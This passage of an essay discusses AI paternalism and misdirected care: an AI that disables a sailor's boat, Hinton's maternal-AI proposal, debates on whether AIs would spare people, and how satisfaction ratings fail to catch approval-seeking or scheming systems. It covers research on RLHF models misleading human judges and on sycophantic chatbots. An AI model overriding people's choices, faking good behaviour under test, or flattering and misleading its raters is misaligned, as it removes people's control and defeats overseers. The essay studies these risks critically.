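A guardian that does care can go wrong in two ways. Suppose Ruth is 75 and sails alone. An AI that thinks only a long life matters would take away her boat, and it would be wrong about what is good for her, because sailing is a large part of what makes her life worth living. A wiser AI considers everything, including her friends at the harbor and the chance that she will drown, and correctly concludes that she would be better off giving up sailing this winter. It tells her so, she disagrees, and it disables the boat. Better information about Ruth would correct the first AI but not the second, which is already right about what is good for her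 and goes wrong by imposing it.

Dworkin's entry separates two proposed limits on paternalism. A *weak* paternalist will interfere with someone's means but not with his ends. She would stop a man from jumping out of a window if he believed he would float to the ground, but not if he was jumping because he thought it was important to be spontaneous. A *soft* paternalist will interfere only to find out whether someone is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back until he understood the danger, and then let him cross if he still wanted to. An AI that followed this rule would stop Ruth if she had missed a storm warning, tell her about the storm, and untie the boat if she insisted.

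The two mistakes can differ even if running her own life is part of what is good for Ruth. Dworkin notes that some people think it is as impossible to make someone better off by infringing her autonomy as by putting her in Nozick's experience machine. On that view, an AI that overrides Ruth has misjudged her good. But an AI could count autonomy as a good and still override her, for example by stopping one dangerous voyage to preserve twenty years of other choices. Dworkin describes this justification, in which a restriction now protects more autonomy later, and attributes it to Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery. It is reasonable in the case of slavery, but an AI that maximized everyone's future choices could use it to justify a great deal of supervision.

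Seana Shiffrin, writing about contract law in 2000, instead located the wrong in taking over decisions that belong to another person. The paternalist replaces that person's judgment with her own because she thinks hers is better, and so treats a competent adult like a child. Shiffrin doubts that the paternalist must be acting for the other person's good, which makes her account easier to apply to machines. We don't need to know whether an AI cares about Ruth to see that it has taken a decision that was hers. When Underhill complains that the humanoids can do everything better than men, one of them replies, "Naturally we are superior." The humanoids may be better at deciding, but on Shiffrin's account that doesn't entitle them to make people's decisions for them.

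Some writers think paternalism wrongs people by insulting them. *A Third Theory of Paternalism* argues that paternalism implies that the other person can't make good judgments for herself, and that expressing this is normally impermissible. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism*, criticizes accounts that define paternalism by such a negative judgment. He argues that they end up abandoning the familiar idea that paternalists act for the recipient's good, and that they eventually leave out what the paternalist actually thinks. A superintelligent AI raises a further difficulty because the insulting judgment might be true. Ruth could still resent it, but if the insult were the only thing wrong, we would have a fairly weak case against an AI that did know better and was tactful about it.

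### A kind master is still a master

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, people would survive at their sufferance, and with luck might become their pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that we should not want to be lucky in this way. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which comes from the republican tradition in political thought. The argument runs roughly as follows:

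1. People are free only if nobody dominates them. It is not enough that nobody happens to interfere with them.
2. One party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does.
3. Power is arbitrary unless something forces it to follow the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. They must be able to contest its decisions effectively and, in the last resort, to overthrow it.
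4. A superintelligent AI could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
5. Such an AI would therefore dominate people, however kind it was, and they would not be free.

Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of superintelligence, we have strong reason to stop the research that might produce it. Making the AI friendly would not remove the problem, because people would still be its pets, like a dog with a kind owner and the run of the house.

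Pettit calls his informal check for domination the eyeball test. Free citizens can look each other in the eye without bowing or flattering, because none of them is at another's mercy. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would have reason to pander to it, as cats and dogs try to please us so that we will feed them, and would find it hard to plan while worrying about how it might react.

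Suppose an AI understands perfectly what is good for Ruth, gives her advice only when she asks, and never touches her boat. It makes neither of the guardian's two mistakes. On Sparrow's view it still wrongs her, because she can sail only as long as it lets her. The wrong comes from the AI's power to stop her, so whoever gave it that power shares the blame.

### Can power over people be legitimate?

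Someone could reject the first premise and say that Ruth is free as long as nobody actually stops her. This is *negative liberty*, which Isaiah Berlin made famous. Sparrow suspects that it appeals to many writers on friendly AI partly because their funders already have great power over the people who use their products. That might explain why they hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false. Both accounts condemn the humanoids, who interfere all the time, and they disagree only about a guardian that could interfere but doesn't.

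Another reply is that the AI's kindness might be guaranteed. Sparrow answers that an AI that never wants to harm people still dominates them if it could harm them if it wanted to. He thinks people would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits, and it may push them too far. A dam could drown the town below it, but it doesn't dominate the town, because it has no will that could turn against anyone. If an AI's makers could show that no situation would ever lead it to want to hurt people, its power would look more like the dam's, and the remaining worry would be whether the makers were right about the AI.

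The most promising reply accepts Pettit's account of freedom and uses it against Sparrow. Pettit doesn't think all great power is domination, since the laws of a well-run democracy interfere with citizens but leave them free. Suppose a town puts an AI in charge of its water supply under a charter. Residents can challenge its decisions before a council, and the charter lapses every year unless they vote to renew it. The AI has a lot of power, but the residents set the terms of that power and can revoke them, so by Pettit's standard the AI does not dominate them.

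The terms could include some paternalism. Dworkin's entry mentions the idea that people might agree in advance to compulsory seat belts because they know they tend to give too little weight to the future. Similarly, Ruth might ask an AI to lock her boat whenever she has been drinking. If she can cancel the arrangement when sober, the AI is carrying out her decision.

Sparrow considers a proposal of this kind, in which people decide what they want and the AI acts only as their executive. He sees some merit in it but argues that a government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that it must lose power if its reasons don't convince citizens. A superintelligence that gave up control of the water supply when the charter lapsed would do so because it chose to, and the residents would still depend on its goodwill.

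This answer depends on premise 4, which Sparrow takes from the writers he criticizes and calls "an article of faith". If people can build very useful AIs that they can still switch off, the charter works. The answer may also imply that every republic is unfree, because citizens of a republic depend on how other people are disposed to behave. A president who loses an election, for example, leaves office partly because soldiers and officials won't help her stay. Republics deal with this by dividing power among many people who can check each other. The town might get similar protection from several AIs with different makers, if they didn't collude. Sparrow's argument is much stronger against a single AI with no rivals and no off switch.

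Even then, people value other things besides freedom from domination. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but insists that we should see the prospect as a threat. A man whose daughter is dying of a disease that only the AI can cure might reasonably agree in exchange for the cure.

### Caring about people in the wrong way

Sparrow grants, for the sake of argument, that the AI would be friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares think its affection would probably be distorted. One example on their If Anyone Builds It website is of people preserved in amber.

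An AI that froze people would be wrong about what is good for them, because it would value their continued existence but not the experience that freezing ends. Keeping a woman alive when she wants to die is harder to classify. If her remaining years would be miserable, the AI has misjudged what is good for her. If she is mistaken and they would be happy, it may have judged correctly but still taken over a decision that belongs to her. An AI that kept a last generation comfortable but childless might be right about their comfort. But if it considered only comfort, it would overlook that many people want children and care what happens after they die.

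Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would come to love its makers as parents. They point out that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. They connect such care in humans with grown children staying in the family and helping to raise their siblings, which gave those who did it an evolutionary advantage. Nothing in an AI's training corresponds to this history. This suggests that human-like devotion is unlikely to arise by itself, but leaves open whether developers could train for it.

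A much smaller example of misguided protection comes from the video game Minecraft. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, repeatedly walled players into a small box to "protect" them from threats. A note traces the anecdote to a post on X involving two different Claude models.

We can't tell from an anecdote on social media how common the behavior was. The model's instructions also matter a great deal, because if somebody had told it to protect the players, it was following that instruction, though badly. People who play Minecraft often wall themselves in at night to keep monsters out, so the model may have picked up a standard tactic from writing about the game. Yudkowsky and Soares list the anecdote among signs that AIs have inhuman psychologies, but it is weak evidence for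 that because humans use the same tactic. It is even weaker evidence that the model had safety as a goal. A model with that goal would have kept trying to confine players after they had told it to stop, and would have found new ways to do so when they dug themselves out.

### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, wants developers to deliberately make AIs protective. Speaking in Las Vegas in August 2025, he criticized companies for trying to keep AI submissive. Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* quotes his objection that systems much smarter than us would find ways around our control. Hinton proposed giving them something like maternal instincts instead. According to Entrepreneur, he said that AI will replace us if it doesn't parent us, and he called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model" of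 a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

Hinton therefore accepts something close to Sparrow's premise 4 but draws a different conclusion. If somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, one that cares about people is better than one that doesn't. He also argues that only caring AIs would protect us from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*.

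But a baby controls her mother only in a limited sense. She can get fed by crying, but she can't make her mother give her the scissors. She also can't contest her mother's decisions or dismiss her, so she lacks the kind of control that Pettit thinks freedom requires. A human mother also expects her baby to grow into an adult whose refusals matter, as in Darwall's example of the toddler and the broccoli. Hinton wrote on one of his slides that the AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", which suggests that people would never outgrow its care.

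In a 1991 interview, Williamson traced the feeling behind "With Folded Hands" to his first years on a mountain ranch in Mexico, where his mother was terrified by the surroundings and kept him in a crib too long. He remembered feeling overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them.

Other critics have questioned the comparison itself. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li told CNN that it was "the wrong way to frame it" (reproduced in Fanatical Futurist, 2025). Harrison Dupré, in *Mommy Issues*, asks whether a maternal instinct even exists. Hinton's proposal depends only on reliable care, whether or not it comes from an instinct, but he has said that he doesn't know how to build such care into a machine. In an interview with TMTPost (*Maternal Instincts are Key to AI's Co-existence With Humans*), he said that evolution had put a huge amount of work into letting babies control their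 mothers. Even so, some mothers neglect their children. Humanity survives this because there are billions of mothers, but if a superintelligence failed in the same way, it might be the only one we had.

By September 2026, Hinton himself expected that a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people, "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He thought it would push them aside only when this was essential to its task.

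Hinton has also become less sure that an AI's care for us would last. In 2025, he said that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. This is a reasonable argument about an AI that already cares, since it would judge any change to its goals by its current goals. In October 2026, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, he questioned whether a protective drive could endure in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). Developers could try to make the drive permanent, but Sparrow warns that locking in an AI's motives makes it more likely that its fixed idea of our interests will come to differ from our own.

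## A small or partial concern for people

Hinton wants AIs to care about people as strongly as a mother cares about her baby. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that a far weaker concern might keep people alive, because a very powerful AI would lose so little by leaving them alone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, has argued with Nate Soares about whether AIs are likely to have such a concern and whether people would be glad of it.

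### The price of sparing people

Yudkowsky notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share to let sunlight reach Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but would pay only if he wanted to.

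Christiano agrees that the outcome depends on what the AI wants. In comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI only a trillionth to a billionth more resources. He argued that even a tiny preference for people to live, or for them to die, would outweigh so small a gain. Humanity would spend a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on many things it hardly cares about, such as respecting gods it is fairly sure don't exist. Even a tiny share of the resources could also be large in absolute terms. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025), about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them would be four galaxies.

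Yudkowsky points out that even if Arnault spent all his money on random things at $77 each, he would pay for fewer than three billion, and there are many more possible things than that. But people would not be a random cause to an AI, because they built it, wrote most of what it learned from, and have dealt with it constantly. Christiano thinks this gives an AI many ways to end up caring about them slightly.

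Sparing people could sometimes require an AI to give up a lot. If AIs are at war, one that slows its factories for a few days to keep the planet habitable could lose a large share of everything to a rival. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. He thought complete indifference was a less likely cause than war between AIs, killings during the takeover, or AIs with other plans for Earth or its people.

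These other plans matter even when sparing people is cheap. Let k be how much an AI values people living as they wish, m how much it values the best alternative use of the same people or planet, and c the value of the extra resources it would gain by not sparing them. It leaves people alone only if

k > m + c

Suppose k is a millionth of everything the AI values and c is a billionth. If m is zero, people are safe. But if the AI would prefer people who never felt lonely, and that preference makes m two millionths, it will alter them even though leaving them alone would barely set back its other goals. A goal about people can raise k, m or both, so we can't tell just from knowing that an AI has such a goal whether people are safer than they would be with an indifferent AI.

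### Are humans kind to weaker creatures?

The longer exchange took place under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano used "kindness" to mean caring at least slightly that whatever weak agents exist get what they want. Soares thought the word suggested too much and called this kind of caring *pseudokindness*. A pseudokind AI would spend some of its resources satisfying weaker agents' preferences, under some reading of "satisfying".

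Christiano's main evidence is that humans have this kind of concern. He says that we care a little about actual cows getting what *they* want, as well as having tastes about cows that some improved cow-shaped object might satisfy better. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak agents. Since humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have seen, he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would have less than a millionth of our kindness.

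Soares doubts that humans are pseudokind in this sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He and Yudkowsky make a similar point about conservation in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. People campaign for pandas while giant earwigs die out unnoticed. If they had the technology, many would also redesign the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living animals, so that it at least numbed its victims. An AI that loved nature in this way might breed humans who had no music.

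Christiano replies that if the creatures hated the help, most people would try something else. Some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but he considers them unusual. His reply weakens the examples from nature, because nobody can ask a fish or a screwworm fly whether it wants the help. It is less convincing about people, because governments in several countries took indigenous children from their families to educate them even though the parents objected.

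Human treatment of farm animals also counts against Christiano's argument, since people can spend generously on animal welfare and still keep hens in cages. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* answers that farm animals suffer because people extract something from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no practical use for people. This is reassuring if the AI is otherwise indifferent to people, but not if it wants their approval or smiles, because it then has a use for them.

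### Would training make an AI kind?

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on many accidents of our history, such as our ancestors trading favors, living among relatives and using empathy to predict each other. Machines have no such history, so he expects almost none of them to be kind. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, he argues, then kindness didn't require one rare combination, and other minds probably have their own causes of kindness. An AI might become kinder by imitating people who are often kind, or by getting high scores for behaving kindly. Christiano says he could accept odds of 50% or somewhat lower that an AI would be kind, but not odds near zero.

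One counterargument did impress him. Evolution shaped humans mostly while they were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness lowers its scores, a clever AI may learn to do without it. Kindness usually raises a chatbot's scores because raters like it. But raters also like flattery, so training on their scores could produce a model that only seems kind.

Another participant, Oliver Habryka, doubts that kindness towards existing people would survive much reflection. He imagines someone from a pre-modern society who is shocked that future people do nothing for the gods in the sky. The future people do nothing because they no longer think "gods" describes anything real, not because they have become harsh. An AI might similarly decide that "what existing humans want" was a confused idea and direct its kindness to some idealized creature instead. Greenblatt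 replied that most humans, after reflection, would still want to preserve people who wanted to live. If Greenblatt is right, human kindness would survive reflection better than Habryka suggests, but an AI might not reflect in the same way.

### What counts as satisfying a preference

Soares's main objection is that there are many ways to satisfy people's preferences, and most would be bad for us. He asks, for example, whether a pseudokind AI would let a baby grow up, given that the baby has never expressed a wish to.

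*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes several AIs that devote a small share of their resources to "free people getting what they want". One grants every wish within an energy budget, and humanity survives until somebody wishes for its destruction. Another prevents this by keeping people apart, but all except the most careful ruin their own minds with their wishes. A third satisfies people's desire for revenge as readily as their desire for love. A fourth counts nearly all living things as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions, to argue that an AI has to care about us in precisely the right way.

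Christiano thinks the target is larger than this suggests, because people who try to respect someone's preferences usually consider autonomy as well as wishes. In his view, an AI would only need to avoid outcomes that people consider as bad as death, and people can tell it which ones those are. It would not need to work out what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Soares answers that people might never protest. They could approve each small change and end up as something they would have rejected at the start, like a teenager with the power to commit himself permanently to his current philosophy. This objection works well against an AI that grants wishes, but less well against one that mostly leaves people alone. In a comment on the exchange, Vladimir Nesov suggested that strict nonintervention is a first approximation to pseudokindness. The AI would give humanity some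 resources and protect it from outside influence, but it would still have to decide what to do if one person enslaved the rest.

Soares and Christiano would agree that a planet of redesigned humans was a failure, but they disagree about how likely it is. Soares said that he doesn't count it as survival if an AI builds an optimized facsimile of humanity. The kindness Christiano describes rules this out too, because it is directed at the creatures that already exist. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them instead of killing them. He gave this at least a 1 in 1,000 chance and wasn't sure where he would end up.

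For Christiano to be right, an AI would have to care about existing people, change course when they object, have no plans for them that outweigh this care, and keep these traits as it redesigns itself. Soares can be right if any one of these conditions fails. How much this favors Soares depends on whether the conditions are independent. An AI that learned from human writing what it means to respect someone would probably also learn that respect includes accepting a refusal. If training instead gives an AI many separate habits because each one scored well, the AI could easily have some of these traits and lack the others.

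### Values with a piece missing

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the common assumption that an AI with half of our values would produce a future half as good as one with all of them. In their example, which comes from a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky, an AI has every human value except a preference for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever.

They distinguish loading some human values into an AI from loading all of them at a low weight. Suppose the value of a day is its pleasure multiplied by its novelty. An AI that gives both a low weight might spend ten units of resources on people, five on each, for a value of 5 × 5 = 25. An AI that values pleasure but not novelty might spend a million units on pleasure and none on novelty, for a value of 1,000,000 × 0 = 0. People would be better off with the first AI, even though it spends far less on them.

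The result depends on multiplying pleasure and novelty. If we added them instead, the second AI would produce a dull but very valuable future. Multiplication seems closer to the truth here, since few people would want to repeat even a perfect day forever. But some goods can probably make up for the loss of others. Most people would still want to live in a world without music, even though it would be poorer.

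Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to have every human value except novelty, because engineers who could load all the others would almost certainly be able to stop the AI and add the missing one. Yudkowsky has said that current methods are so crude that such a near miss is unlikely. He expects an AI to learn values that are roughly right for the situations it trained on, and then to pursue them in situations where they lead to quite different results. In a story by Conitzer, humans who are devoted to ants risk their lives to spear an anteater. When the ants later start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know what to do, or even whether they should do anything.

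### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small errors in an AI's values need not be disastrous. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after a great deal of thought, so human values cover a region rather than a single point. A future controlled by an AI with values inside that region would be no worse for you, on average, than one controlled by other humans.

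Grace also questions whether the missing-novelty example is the right kind of error. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but a program that learns from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. Children make that mistake when they draw from memory, much as philosophers leave out boredom when they list human values from memory. A trained AI would be more likely to value satisfaction slightly too much compared with joy. Grace writes that she can't describe a slight difference of this sort that would be catastrophic.

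Grace adds that more data makes the learned values more accurate, which is true if the data describe what people value. If the data are ratings, more of them will teach the AI to predict ratings better, including the higher ratings that people give to flattery. Grace also excludes an AI that only pretends to have the values its trainers want. Such an AI's real goals could be almost anything.

Another weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an AI that maximizes something looks for an extreme. Carlsmith argues that a system with a slightly odd concept of a cat can recognize cats reliably, but the image that best fits that concept could be very strange. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes a comparison between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and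 negative utilitarians, who want to minimize suffering. These two groups of philosophers think in similar ways and belong to the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would empty it.

Carlsmith concludes from cases like this that if tiny differences in values are fatal, then most people would also create a worthless future by each other's standards. Doubting this is a reason to be less confident in the argument, although AIs probably differ from people much more than people differ from each other. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that much depends on how superintelligence arrives, because AIs that rapidly rewrite themselves are likely to become maximizers, while those that emerge from an economy where customers want reliable products may not.

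Carlsmith thinks an AI's refusals can tolerate more error than its ambitions, and he explains why by imagining two AIs. One is honest, and the other has a slightly different trait that he calls "schmonesty". The two traits lead to the same behavior in training but to different behavior in some odd cases. If honesty would stop the first AI from lying its way to power, schmonesty might well stop the second, because schmonesty only has to rule out the lies that would matter. Honest people also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and we don't conclude that some of them must be liars.

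He admits that refusals can fail. An AI that wants Ruth to be safe but refuses to touch her boat might instead persuade the authorities to close the harbor. An AI can also abandon a weak refusal when enough is at stake. He agrees that relying on superintelligent machines with strange motives would be extremely dangerous, even if their refusals had held so far.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI's willingness to accept correction matters more than its having exactly the right idea of human good. They doubt this willingness would last, because a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike those in its training. Carlsmith replies that developers could make an AI smarter while it has no dangerous options, then test it at that level before giving it any. His hope depends on developers doing this and on the AI not faking good behavior during the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares would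 need to show that unfamiliar situations will make an AI seek power, not just behave oddly.

### Near misses

In the outcomes discussed so far, the worst is that people die or lose what makes their lives good. A *near miss* is an AI whose values are close to human values, so its errors are about people. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that some near misses could cause far more suffering than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips.

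Tomasik's extreme case is an AI that has a perfect description of human values, V, but maximizes −V because of a sign error, and so creates whatever people hate most. He calls this a toy example, but small errors do sometimes reverse a message. In 2016, an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". The mistake helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a typo that produced gibberish would have done no harm.

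In a slightly more realistic case, an AI tries to fill space with happy creatures but gets their brains a little wrong, so they are depressed or anxious. Tomasik also mentions a Buddhist tradition of freeing captive animals out of compassion. It has become a business in which organizations order birds to release and hunters catch them again. Hunters would not trap birds for this purpose if people did not care about them.

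Tomasik expects the risk to rise and then fall as alignment research improves, because an AI built without any research would not aim at human values at all, and one built with perfect research would have exactly the right values. In a rough calculation, he supposes that the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering could then prevent at most that millionth, but an AI whose goal was accidentally reversed would create all the suffering that is possible. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, giving an AI values that oppose suffering does more harm than good on average. This result depends on two invented numbers, and Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic.

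He isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that knew most of our values might avoid the most extreme agony, while an indifferent one would run painful simulations whenever they were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create fewer minds that can feel.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that discussions of superintelligence should consider severe suffering as well as extinction. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding some very bad outcomes is easier than achieving one ideal outcome. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the reference site Arbital, turns a similar idea into a design rule. The rule is that developers should keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce a hyperexistential risk, meaning an outcome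 worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that maximizes V breaks this rule because changing one sign would make it maximize −V. Such an AI also contains a description of the worst possible future, which somebody could use to threaten it.

Yudkowsky explains why adding a decoy to the AI's goal would not protect people if the goal's sign flipped. The decoy would make some harmless event, such as a particular code appearing on a piece of paper, count as the worst thing that can happen, so that an AI with a flipped goal would fill the universe with paper. But an AI given this goal would notice that nobody has any reason to print the code except that the decoy forbids it, so it would leave the decoy out of its successor.

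He prefers to give early AIs limited tasks and to avoid fully describing human values to them, especially which fates are worse than death. If people label examples for the AI, they can give death and anything worse the same label. But language models trained on human writing already have information about what people dread. Developers can still follow the labeling advice, and can avoid making "learn everything people value" an AI's goal. Using the same label may have a drawback, because an AI that can't distinguish death from torture would have no basis for choosing which to prevent first.

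Many of the goals in earlier sections would leave people content, like the woman with electrodes in her brain, or feeling nothing, like the people in amber. A goal about people would cause enough suffering to be worse than indifference only if the AI kept or created many minds that can suffer, and its mistake made them suffer. The AI that paralyzed people's faces into smiles could meet both conditions, but the one that used electrodes would not. Whether the electrodes are better than extinction depends partly on whether a pleasant life without freedom is better than no life.

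## Why satisfied people are weak evidence of a safe AI

The woman with electrodes in her brain would probably give the highest rating to the AI that put them there. If the AI's makers relied on her rating, they would conclude that it was working well.

*Satisfaction-based oversight* means judging an AI by whether the people it affects approve, stay, or report being content. Companies have good reasons to do this, since people often notice when a product serves them badly, and asking them is easy. If a city gave its residents an AI health adviser, for example, the managers could check residents' ratings of its answers, count complaints, measure how many people keep using it, or survey residents on whether they are happy with it.

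These measures can disagree. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns against treating a change in use, such as asking a chatbot for advice more often, as interchangeable with an outcome that people report, such as being less satisfied with their human relationships. Each measure also misses some people. A resident with a wrong diagnosis complains only if she finds out it was wrong. A man with no other doctor may keep using an adviser he dislikes. A survey of current users leaves out everyone who has quit or died.

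### The argument

Those gaps exist for any product. An AI that wants people to be satisfied creates a further problem:

1. The overseers judge the AI by how satisfied people are.
2. The AI's goal is people's satisfaction, or something that usually raises it, such as pleasure or praise.
3. So the better the AI does by its own standard, the better it looks to the overseers.
4. An AI that does the intended job well also tends to satisfy people.
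5. So the overseers can't tell from satisfaction alone whether the AI is doing its job or only pursuing its own goal.

An AI can satisfy people and still be unsafe without hiding anything. Cotra's Schemer pleases people to hide its real goals, so its ratings would collapse once it had enough power to stop pretending. An approval-seeker's ratings might stay high even after it took over, because it would still want approval.

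The fourth premise is only that a good AI *tends* to satisfy people. A good health adviser has to tell some residents they drink too much, and some of them will resent it. So overseers who choose whichever of two systems satisfies people more may choose the worse one, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update that trial users had liked.

### What a low complaint rate tells us

None of this makes satisfaction worthless as evidence. How much it tells the overseers depends on which failure they are worried about.

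Suppose the city's managers think there is a 70% chance that the adviser wants what is good for residents' health, and a 10% chance each that it is hostile, indifferent or approval-seeking. After a year, hardly anyone has complained. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing so few complaints if it were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. With some invented figures:

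| What the adviser wants | Probability before | Chance of few complaints | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' health | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| To harm residents | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Something unrelated to residents | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Residents' approval | 10% | 95% | 14% |

The managers should now be more confident in the adviser, mainly because they can nearly rule out hostility. But they should also think it more likely than before that the adviser wants their approval. That possibility now makes up about four-fifths of the remaining risk.

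Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help. If ten years passed with few complaints and each year counted as independent evidence, the probability that the AI is an approval-seeker would rise to 44%. The true rise would be much smaller, because whatever kept complaints low in one year would probably keep them low in the next. The probability rises only on the assumption that an approval-seeker draws fewer complaints than a good adviser. If both drew equally few, the complaint rate would not distinguish them.

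The figure for hostility applies only if a hostile AI acts on its hostility. One waiting for a better opportunity might get as few complaints as a good adviser, and the managers would then have learned almost nothing about it.

### Convincing without being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues directly measured the gap between approval and quality in an early experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models with standard methods and compared the versions before and after training from feedback. In one task, the models answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice. In the other, the models wrote short programs.

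The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. They paid more for correct judgments. Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward model, but barely raised the share of outputs that were correct.

The judges also became less accurate after the models were trained. When the reward model had learned from judgments on this particular task, the judges' overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. In the same setup, on questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, the judges accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with coherent arguments and with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

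Three minutes is very little time for a passage of several thousand words. People without a time limit had established the correct answers, so careful checking could have caught these errors. But most people who rate a chatbot's answer spend less than three minutes on it.

### Rating advice that makes people behave worse

Researchers can't check advice about personal conflicts against a correct answer, but they can compare what people think of the advice with what they do after receiving it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* first appeared in October 2025 with two experiments. The version *Science* published in March 2026 has three, with 2,405 participants in total.

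The researchers first tested 11 models on advice questions, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the other one. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined disputes, where willingness fell by 21% and 28%. Participants who wrote to the other person apologized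 or admitted fault 50% of the time after sycophantic advice and 75% of the time otherwise.

Yet across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. They often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI wrote it, but it influenced them just as much.

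The experiments compared the flattering model with one that disapproved of the participant's behavior, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. So they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with this by adding a second step that removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

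The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. The chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters, chosen because uncritical support could do some damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one and felt better after them. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, even though they spent as much time with other people as before. This is probably because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, so friends and family seemed less special.

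An overseer who asked these people about the chatbot would have seen only good results, because the decline appeared when the researchers asked about something else.

Retention would also have looked good. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. People may also return because using an AI has changed what they want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. But the researchers asked them immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted.

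### Half a million thumbs

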